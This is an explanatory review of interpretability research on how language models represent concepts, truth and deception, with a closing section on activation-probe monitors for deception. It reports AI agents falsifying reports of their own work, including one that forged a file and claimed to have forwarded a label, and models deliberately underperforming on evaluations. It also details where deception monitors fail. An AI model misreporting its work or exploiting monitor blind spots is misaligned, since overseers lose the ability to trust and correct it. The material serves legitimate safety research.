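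A model must also track which language to produce, and it seems to do so partly with other components. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that changing a small set of features in the final layers changes the output language. *Translation Heads* (2026) identifies separate attention heads for translation and for the target language. In one model, the vector from the language head for Portuguese corresponds to words such as "Brazilian" and "Portuguese". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole words by meaning, and the model can express their representations in several languages. These heads affect the output and work across languages, at least for copying.

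### Can a concept be both general and causally active?

Many accounts of concepts, including Fodor's and Freiesleben's, require a concept to be both general and causal. If function vectors are causal but not general, and concept vectors are the reverse, then neither is a concept on these accounts. The networks in Lovering and Pavlick's unit tests had a related problem, since removing a property's representation did not stop the classifier from using that property.

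Concept vectors do steer the model. Vectors from every source made "sweet" more likely, so later layers can use them. However, they have little effect unless the relation is already present in the prompt. In the 2025 study, with no examples in the prompt, function vectors made Llama 3.1 70B give the antonym 58 percent of the time, and concept vectors only 2 percent. The researchers also strengthened the concept vectors tenfold before adding them. As with the door units in the image generator, these results show what an inserted signal can do, but they don't establish what the model's own signal normally does.

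Activation patching could miss a signal that the model uses. It replaces the output of one head at a time in a prompt that contains no consistent relation. A head that only strengthens a relation already in the prompt would have little to strengthen, and if several heads do the same thing, patching one alone might have little effect. A better test would switch off all the concept heads together while the model answers intact prompts.

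That experiment would also help decide between two explanations Opiełka and colleagues suggest. One is that concept heads detect the relation and function heads carry it out. Switching off the concept heads should then disturb the function heads and make the model's answers worse. The other is that the concept heads are a backup, in which case switching them off should do little unless the function heads are off too. The two kinds of head occur in similar layers, which fits a backup somewhat better, because heads in the same layer can't pass information to each other.

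If detection and execution are separate steps, someone who equates concepts with abilities can credit the model as a whole with the concept of an antonym. People, too, can recognise that two words are opposites without being able to produce the opposite of a given word. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that Llama sometimes had the right concept vector but gave the wrong answer. Someone who wants a concept to be a single item in the system will be less satisfied, but the function vectors may still contain such an item. To find it, researchers would need to subtract the effect of the format, check whether the remainder is the same in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and test whether it alone makes the model produce antonyms in both.

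## What context does to concepts inside language models

The format of a prompt can change a language model's signal for a relation such as "antonym". Context also changes how a model represents single words. Over a long conversation, a direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start can reverse. The tool that researchers often use to list a model's features can also make one concept look like many.

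### How a prompt moves a word

Hu and colleagues, who found that a prompt moves each word's pattern in its own direction, put about 1,000 English words into six short prompts. The neutral prompt was "Thinking of the following concept", followed by the word. The other five framed the word in terms of its category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. For each word and framing, they calculated a displacement:

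displacement = activations for the word in the framing − activations for the word in the neutral prompt

The researchers used 23 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text, not to chat.

The displacements for a framing differed greatly, though they would all be identical if the representations were factorised. In the four models for which Hu and colleagues report the spread, the direction along which the displacements differed most explained only 7 to 15 percent of their variance, so no single direction dominates.

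That figure leaves out any movement that all the words share, because variance measures differences from the average. If every word moved 10 units in one common direction and 1 unit in a direction of its own, the representation would be nearly factorised, but the leading direction could explain very little of the variance.

A second measure does include the common movement. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was roughly 38 to 50 degrees, whereas random movements would give about 90. If the words' departures from that direction are unrelated, the cosine between two words' displacements is about 0.4 to 0.6, close to the average of 0.54 that Uselis and colleagues found in large vision models. So a framing has a substantial effect shared by all words and a further effect that differs by word. This fits the researchers' view that steering with a single vector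 is a useful approximation that leaves out the word-specific effect.

The word-specific part is partly systematic. Words that resemble many other words in their usage moved less (correlations between −0.22 and −0.32), and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones (−0.21 to −0.41). These correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained. Each framing also had only one wording, so some of the movement may come from the particular words in the prompt. Such effects can be large, as with the image generators that drew shapes in the wrong place after someone added "the" to the prompt.

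### What different models share

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of movement is the same in different models. Because the units of one model don't correspond to those of another, they compared the relations among displacements rather than the displacements themselves. They held out a fifth of the words. For each held-out word, they measured how similar its displacement in one model was to the displacements of the remaining words. They then averaged the remaining words' displacements in a second model, using those similarities as weights.

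Suppose that in Qwen the displacement of "hammer" has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "saw" and 0.2 with that of "hope". If these were the only other words, the prediction for Llama would be

hammer = 0.8 × saw + 0.2 × hope

where each word stands for its displacement in Llama. The researchers made such predictions from Qwen 2.5 7B for three models from other families. The predictions were consistently better than those with shuffled weights, both for how far a word moved and for how its direction differed from the average. This is good evidence that the models share part of the pattern, but shuffled weights are a low bar, so it doesn't show that they share most of it.

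More capable models also agreed more closely with the most capable one, Qwen 2.5 32B. Agreement correlated strongly with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (0.78), but not significantly with model size (0.31).

The models could agree simply because they learned from similar text. To check this, Hu and colleagues compared them with word2vec and GloVe, two programs that learn only from which words occur together. They also compared the models with the same models after scrambling which words appeared in which prompts. The models agreed with each other much more than with the two programs or the scrambled versions. But this check tested only where the representations of words lie in a given prompt, not how they move between prompts.

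### Stability through relations

Hu and colleagues use these results to suggest how a concept can be both stable and flexible, a puzzle they trace partly to Casasanto and Lupyan. In their account, a concept is stable because its relations to other concepts remain consistent, and flexible because context moves each concept differently.

Representations can move while the relations between them stay the same. Suppose a model represents "door" as (1, 0), "gate" as (0.8, 0.6) and "hope" as (0, 1), and a new framing changes these to (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0) respectively. All three pairwise cosines are unchanged; for "door" and "gate", the cosine is 0.8 in both framings. But a probe that recognised doors and gates because their first number exceeded 0.5 would miss both in the new framing. On this proposal, the model would still have a stable concept of a door even though the probe had stopped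 working.

The experiments compare relations among words across models under the same framing, so they don't yet show that these relations stay the same within one model when the framing changes, as the proposal requires. To test this, researchers could compare one model's similarities among the 1,000 words in the neutral prompt with its similarities in the sensory prompt. Some should differ, since a sensory prompt ought to bring lemons closer to canaries and a prompt about categories ought to move them apart. The proposal therefore needs to specify which relations have to stay the same.

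Some changes also matter even though they preserve every relation between the patterns. If a framing multiplied all the patterns by −1, the cosines between them would stay the same, but a direction that used to mark true statements would now mark false ones. A similar reversal can happen during a conversation, though only for some of the statements.

### A factuality direction that reverses

Lampinen and colleagues looked for a direction that represents factuality in the chat model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as its answer, and recorded the activations at the answer. A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, learned to give factual answers higher scores than false ones. The researchers summarised its performance on a set of questions with a *margin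 score*:

margin = sum over the questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose that for the question about sound, "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the false answer now scores higher along the direction. If the conversation lowers both original scores by 4, the question still adds 5, although a probe that accepts any answer above 0 would now reject both. The margin therefore reflects which answer scores higher and doesn't change when both scores shift equally.

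A simple prompt reversed the direction. The user announced that it was "opposite day", and two sample questions followed with absurd answers, such as that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, as did both directions in Qwen3 14B.

The probe might have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one but isn't on opposite day. To rule this out, the researchers trained a new probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and its direction had to favour factual answers in both cases.

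They then gave Gemma transcripts of two conversations it had never had, presented as if it had written the replies. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly before and after.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
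|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Similarly, the new direction's margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. One could dispute which answers about consciousness are factual, since the researchers had to assume that the model does not have experiences. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

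Several variations help to explain the reversal:

- When Gemma wrote the replies itself, in a close repetition of the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.
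- When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin recovered substantially but not completely.
- The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

The steering experiment used a different direction, found at the word before the answer, that predicted whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". Pushing along this direction normally made "Yes" more likely, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. For the questions about consciousness, the push had similar effects before and after the conversation. Because the experiment used a different direction, it doesn't show that the factuality direction measured at the answer influences what the model does.

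### What the reversal means

The reversal could mean that the model's concept of factuality changed, that the model took on a role in which different answers count as true, or that the direction never represented factuality.

The least likely explanation is that the model's concept of factuality changed. We would expect such a change to affect general facts too, but the direction still sorted them correctly. Similarly, a person can come to believe in chakras without changing their idea of what it means for something to be true. At most, the model changed which statements it treats as factual.

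Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. Their best evidence is the argument between two copies, since the direction switched with the speaker while nearly all the conversation stayed the same. The quick recovery after self-criticism is weaker evidence, because an opinion formed during a conversation could also change quickly. The model's connections don't change as it talks, so everything it has learned during the conversation comes from the text so far.

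Research on lying shows how a model could keep track of the facts even as its direction for truth reverses. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B either to be honest or to lie about simple statements. In each condition, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. The two resulting directions were nearly parallel in the layers where true and false statements first separated, but in later layers they diverged until they were almost opposite. The model seems to retrieve the fact and then convert it into the answer it has to give.

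The same thing happened when the model had to say where an object was from another person's point of view. The direction for left and right started out the same as in a control task and then reversed. The model had only worked out what was on someone else's left, which nobody would call a change in its concept of "left". Yang, Chan and colleagues also copied the average outputs of a few attention heads from the lying condition into the honest one. This produced most of the change in the model's answers and turned the directions too. They conclude that the turning and the lying have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

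This supports the role explanation, but the two studies' results don't match exactly. In Gemma, the direction was already reversed at the first layer where factuality was readable, about a third of the way through the model. That may be because Lampinen and colleagues measured activations at the answer itself, and the model could already have done the conversion at earlier words.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that playing a role barely affects what a model represents as true. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and applied a truth probe to false statements those figures would have believed, such as "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They scaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

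Prompts that described a character made Llama 3.3 70B adopt the character's identity every time but did little to change its representation of truth. Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the trained model defended these beliefs just 14 percent of the time when challenged. The role still had a small effect, because false statements the character would have believed scored higher than those the character would have rejected.

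Sturgeon and colleagues tested *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. In Llama, this training raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended its false statements 56 percent of the time. Training can therefore change what a model represents as true much more than the usual ways of giving it a role do.

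It isn't clear why Gemma's direction reversed while Llama's hardly moved. The models, topics and probes were different, and a long conversation may draw a model further into a role than a description of a character does. Lampinen and colleagues also tested answers to questions, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues tested statements in the user's turns. Sturgeon and colleagues found no significant change when they scored the statements as the model's own words, so the difference in speaker probably isn't the whole explanation.

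### Whether the probe ever tracked factuality

In other cases, there is strong evidence that a probe tracks something other than factuality. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested existing probes on examples where the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the question was "What is 7+6?" and the instructions required an answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, was in round brackets, while a wrong answer, 11, was in square brackets.

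Each probe's score is how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. On the bracket test, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39 in Llama 3.3 70B. These probes mostly detected whether the answer followed instructions. The remaining probe failed completely on another test, in which a character privately held a false belief.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples with instructions to give the wrong answer. They tested it on 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. When true and false answers followed the same character description, the probe ranked the true ones higher 97.6 percent of the time. So Llama's activations still distinguished truth from falsehood when the context described a character who denied the facts, and the older probes that failed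 had learned correlates of truth.

The probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained on opposite day also had to handle instructions to give wrong answers, but it still reversed, so obedience doesn't fully explain their result. There may be correlates that nobody has identified. In Gemma 4, for example, one earlier probe did nearly perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for correlates but scored only 0.17 on the characters.

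Running the new probe on the chakra conversation would be a useful next experiment, since von Klinski and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges. If the probe still separated true answers from false ones, that would mean Gemma still represented the facts and the earlier direction had only correlated with truth. If the probe reversed too, the role explanation would become more plausible.

There may also be no single factuality direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes the "truthfulness spectrum" hypothesis that some truth directions work across subjects and others work only within one subject. A probe that mixed the two kinds could keep working on science questions while reversing on questions about chakras.

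The direction in Gemma seems to represent what the model treats as true in its current role. In ordinary conversations this is the same as what is factual, which is why the probe worked. By Freiesleben's standard, the direction shouldn't be called the model's representation of factuality, because in some contexts it is active for the wrong answers. But this isn't evidence that the model has no such representation.

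### How sparse autoencoders divide a concept

Lampinen and colleagues point out that their results are also a problem for sparse autoencoders, because researchers who use them usually assume that a feature means the same thing throughout a text. Even when meanings don't change, sparse autoencoders can split one concept among many features and leave gaps in the features that seem general.

In a common version of a sparse autoencoder, training minimises

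loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the features' activations)

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages activity. The second term is there because people find it easier to interpret a few active features than thousands.

If researchers allow a longer list of features, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For instance, a feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as the replacement of a broad feature by narrow ones that together activate on roughly the same inputs, with almost no overlap between the inputs of different narrow features.

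In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. One feature in an early layer appeared to stand for "starts with S" and was fairly accurate, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). But on the word "short", this feature was inactive and a feature for the word itself was active instead, although the model can spell "short" and an ordinary probe recognised its first letter.

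That feature pointed slightly in the probe's "starts with S" direction, with a cosine of 0.12. This was about a fifth of the general feature's cosine, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the probe's direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect. The specific feature had replaced the general one in this role, an effect the researchers called *feature absorption*. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives another example, a feature for female names that stays inactive on "Lily" because "Lily" has its own feature.

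### Why training rewards the gaps

This happens because the loss penalizes total activation. Let "starts with S" be the direction (1, 0) and "short" be (0, 1). The word "short" has both properties, so its activations are (1, 1). An autoencoder with a feature for each property has to activate both at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead learn one combined direction, (0.71, 0.71), and activate it at strength 1.41, which gives an equally good reconstruction with a lower total. It still uses the general feature for other words that start with S, so that feature now means "starts with S, but isn't *short*".

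Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the more general feature developed a gap. They then found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on real language models, including hundreds released by other researchers. Absorption was more common with longer lists and when fewer features were active at a time. Their measure counts only clear cases, so it probably underestimates the problem.

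*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a system of two features, the usual training penalties favour splitting and absorption because they are calculated separately for each input. The paper adds a penalty calculated across inputs. For each feature, this is the square root of the sum of its squared activations on all the inputs, and the results for the two features are then added together.

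Take three other words with S, along with "short":

| | Activations of general feature | Activations of feature for "short" | Usual penalty | Penalty across inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate properties | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Absorption | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 3.15 |

The usual penalty is lower under absorption, whereas the new one is lower when the properties are represented separately. Jin and colleagues apply it mainly to features with similar directions, since otherwise it would merge unrelated ones. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction quality. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the features' activation strengths meet a certain condition, which they did in 88.1 percent of the absorption cases examined.

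### No single list of features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a long enough list of features would contain a model's true basic ones. It used eight autoencoders, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

They first moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller autoencoder had missed, and if it got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information. Some features improved the reconstruction and others made it worse. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". A larger autoencoder therefore adds new features as well as dividing old ones.

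Some features in the larger autoencoders also resembled several features in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each color and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, so that it needs only one, "blue square". The network is the same in both cases, and it represents color and shape separately. Someone who saw only the nine features could easily conclude that the network represented just the specific combinations.

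To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It described each direction as a sum of about four parts. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so a feature may also contain something specific that its parts don't cover. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single list size is right, and advise researchers to choose one that suits their task.

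### Whether the splitting belongs to the model or the tool

The gaps seem to come mostly from the autoencoder. The artificial activations were built to contain the general feature, and the autoencoder still left a gap in it. In Gemma, a probe for "starts with S" worked on "short", and the model used the part of the activations along the probe's direction. The probe isn't a perfect standard, because it could have combined several signals. But removing that direction had an effect, which it should not have had if Gemma had treated "short" as an exception.

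Splitting is harder to judge. The blue square shows that the tool can cause it, and Jin and colleagues' proof explains why it often will. In other cases the model may have separate signals. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. Both came from the first layer of activations they studied. The model receives the two kinds of word as different inputs, so it may not yet have combined them at that layer. The researchers don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, since both features are easy to identify.

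An autoencoder can also split a concept into several features because the concept takes up more dimensions than the autoencoder can use at once. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder that can use only one direction at a time needs several features to reproduce the circle, even though the model represents all seven days in a single circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that this splitting is unavoidable when an autoencoder must reconstruct a representation accurately with fewer active features than the representation has dimensions. The paper proposes using features that each cover several dimensions.

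The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that a list of directions can reproduce a model's activations without being the list of features the model uses. Showing that the two lists match requires further assumptions about how sparse the model's features are and what form they take.

We would therefore learn little about the door network from finding separate features for Gothic doors and modern doors. In the parallel version of its representation, a door adds 1, 0, 0 in both styles. A Gothic door is 1, 1, 0 and a modern door is 1, −1, 0. An autoencoder saves activity by learning one feature for each, as it did with "short". In the perpendicular version, where a modern door is 0, −1, 1, it also learns two features and activates them at the same strength of 1.41. The two lists of features would have the same labels and activations, although only the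 parallel version has a door component common to both styles.

The parallelism score is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, so it does distinguish them. Researchers who find split features can compute it before concluding that the model has split the concept.

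## Monitoring for deception

Researchers who try to detect deception from a language model's activations may find that the model represents it differently in different settings, much as a network may represent doors differently in churches and offices. They also may not know which of their examples are deceptive, because that depends on what the speaker believes and wants, and on what the speaker expects the listener to infer. Labeling photographs of doors doesn't raise this problem, because whether a photograph shows a door doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it.

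### What counts as deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines *strategic deception* as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Suppose a chatbot says that a backup has finished when it hasn't. If the chatbot misread a log file, it made a mistake. If it knows the truth and wants the user to stop asking, it is deceiving the user. If the user asked it to play a hopeless technician in a comedy, it is acting. The sentence is the same each time, so we can't tell from the words alone which case we have.

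Lying differs from deception, though the two often occur together. In the sense researchers usually test, lying means saying something one believes to be false. An actor does this on stage without deceiving the audience, while a chatbot can deceive a user with a true statement, such as reporting that a backup has finished without mentioning that it skipped half the files.

Smith and colleagues also separate strategic deception from simpler kinds, using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, which it cannot control. An opossum plays dead when threatened, but by instinct. A poker player's bluff is the only strategic deception of the three, because the player chooses it for what it will make the opponent believe.

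Telling a habit from a strategy requires experiments. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be pretending that it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation. With a language model, researchers can change what the listener knows and see whether the model changes what it says.

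### How a deception probe works

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, trained the probes that later studies build on. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Goldowsky-Dill's team gives a model a simple factual statement, such as one that begins "The blue whale is the", as if the model had written it. Each statement appears twice, once after instructions to pretend to be an honest person and once after instructions to pretend to be a deceptive person. The team records the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) and trains a probe to tell which instructions the model received. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true.

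The probe converts a list of activations *h* into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If *w*·*h* + *b* is 2, *p* is 0.88, and if it is −2, *p* is 0.12. To monitor a real response, an operator averages the probe's scores over the response's tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The operator might choose the threshold so that only one in a hundred honest responses triggers the alarm.

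Researchers usually report the *AUC*, which here is the share of pairs in which a deceptive response scores higher than an honest one. It doesn't require a threshold. Von Klinski and colleagues used the same ranking score for truth probes.

Apollo's deception probes transferred impressively from simple facts, with AUCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. But they also gave high scores to some completely honest responses, and follow-up work found that they often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

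It isn't obvious what such a probe learns. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. Differences in the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' performance, and differences in the facts only 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject. But we would expect the same result if the probes detected traces of the instructions' wording, which also stays the same when the facts change.

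*Rift* (2026) is a clear example of this problem. It trained lie probes on a small Qwen model using facts about one of three subjects, such as history or geography, and the probes transferred perfectly to the other two. But every lie used the same prompt template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned the template.

### Lies with and without instructions

A model that deceives a real user has usually not been instructed to do so. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. Each scenario supplied a fact and a question about it. Some scenarios also included an instruction to be honest, to invent something, or to leave something out. Others included no such instruction, only a reason to deceive. The table shows the average of a probe's accuracy on honest responses and its accuracy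 on deceptive ones.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed deception | Tested on spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 100% | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Both probes transfer well, but the one trained on spontaneous deception transfers better. Its training examples contained no instruction to rely on, so it may have had to use something more general. A language model judged which spontaneous responses were deceptive, and Luikham suggests that its less consistent labels may also have kept the probe from relying too much on details of the scenarios.

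The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.52 for invented answers and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They share a component but differ considerably, like the directions in the tilted version of the door example. The difference mattered more when a classifier also had to name the type of deception. A classifier trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16 percent of spontaneous inventions and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions.

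Luikham also steered the model's spontaneous responses with the direction found from instructed omissions. A judge scored the responses for omission on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 49.7 without steering, 17.4 when steering against the direction, and 75.5 when steering along it. So what instructed and spontaneous omissions share affects the model's behaviour.

The best directions for steering came from the last token of the prompt, but a probe for spontaneous deception at that token was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. As with the attention heads for antonyms, the signal that worked best for changing behaviour was different from the one that worked best for recognising it, which is all a monitor has to do.

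### Liars' Bench

The transfer was much worse on Liars' Bench, a collection of tests by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) that varies what models lie about and why. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used four of its tests:

- In the *convincing game*, the model has instructions to persuade the user of something false about itself, for instance that it is human.
- In the *gender secret*, training has taught the model the user's gender and told it to keep this secret, and it denies knowing.
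- In *harmful choices*, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after the user has mentioned a harmful purpose.
- In *harmful knowledge*, it denies knowing how to do something dangerous, although it does know.

They trained probes on conversations from another dataset and applied them to Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives the AUC of the simplest trained probe at two depths. The last column gives the AUC for probes trained on one half of a test and applied to the other half.

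| Test | Early layer | Deeper layer | Trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harmful choices | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harmful knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its probes used activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the response was deceptive. Still, the model's activations clearly contain information that separates lies from honest answers within each test, and the transferred probes mostly fail to detect it. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the deeper probe detected 99 percent of the lies in the convincing game and none in the harmful knowledge test.

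An AUC of 0.13 is far below chance. Reversing the probe's scores would raise it to 0.87, but an operator would have to know in advance that this setting needs the reversal. The AUC was similar, 0.12, for a larger Llama model in the original benchmark. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways.

Alternatively, the probe may never have detected deception. In this test, the honest response admits to dangerous knowledge, while the lie resembles a polite refusal. A probe that responded to anything that looks like bad behaviour would score the honest response higher. Researchers could check this by testing the probe on honest refusals, in which the model says it knows the answer but won't give it.

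More complicated probes didn't solve the problem. Adding products of pairs of activations didn't consistently improve performance, and in Gemma 2 27B, probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well as probes on ordinary activations.

### Matching probes to types of deception

Perhaps one probe is too few. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe for each. They tested these on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. Several of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. Here are the AUCs of Apollo's original instructions and the best targeted probe on some of them:

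| Test | Original instructions | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe for all the datasets, which the researchers chose using a small sample of labelled responses, averaged 0.721. Targeting therefore seems to help more than looking for a better general probe. But the scores in the last column are partly inflated, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results, and with enough probes some would score well by luck.

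Two checks tested whether it helps to know the type of deception in advance. In the first, the probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. The second used a newly generated dataset for each type of deception. The probe for that type beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 datasets, but was among the top three on only eight. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but less than the table suggests.

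One reason is that the probes overlap. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave scores with an average correlation of 0.85. The others fell into two looser groups, except the probe for counterfeits, which belonged to no group. Probes for harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play formed a separate group. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the targeted probes partly detect a common signal of deceptive intent. The correlations fit that view, but they would also arise if the probes all detected something else that tends to accompany deceptive intent.

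In one example from MASK, the model plays a spokesperson for Boeing, and a customer asks whether the company knew about faults in its software. The model answers truthfully. The original probe wrongly flags the answer as deceptive, while the probe for outright lies doesn't. The original probe may be responding to the conflict between a truthful answer and a role in which a lie would be expected.

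### Agents that report on their own work

Language models now also work as *agents*, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as email and web shops. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report truthfully on what they have done. In one task, an agent had to forward an email with a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent reported that it couldn't be read. Another wrote its own text file with the same name as the original, sent it, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label.

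The benchmark has 477 tasks with a source of pressure, such as a faulty tool, a limit on searches or a message from someone in authority. A language model judged whether each run was deceptive by comparing the agent's report with the record of what the agent saw and did. Among nine models, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from none for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the deceptive reports contained an explicit falsehood, which Zhang and colleagues call *falsification*. Nearly all the others concealed something.

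They then ran transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose activations researchers can read, and trained probes on those activations. On runs by Gemini models, the probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979. The table shows how many deceptive runs the probes caught at different thresholds.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsification caught | Any deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
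| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

A monitor can therefore have an excellent AUC but a poor catch rate when the operator tolerates few false alarms. The sample also has only 39 deceptive runs, 37 of which involved falsification, so it provides very little evidence about concealment.

GLM read these reports but did not write them. The probe therefore detected a reader's representation of a report that conflicted with the record, not the intention of the model that wrote it. This isn't a drawback if the aim is to catch false reports, but the result is not evidence about whether deceptive models share an internal signal.

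### Signals inside Claude

The AI company Anthropic has looked for such signals in its own models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a report on the model's tests, released with the model), Anthropic described trying sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for investigating behaviour. By April, the company was using them on a large scale to check transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

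Anthropic first identified features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript and flagged the transcript if this was in the top 1 percent relative to a reference set. Another model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. Anthropic discarded the groups in which Claude was only reading or writing fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

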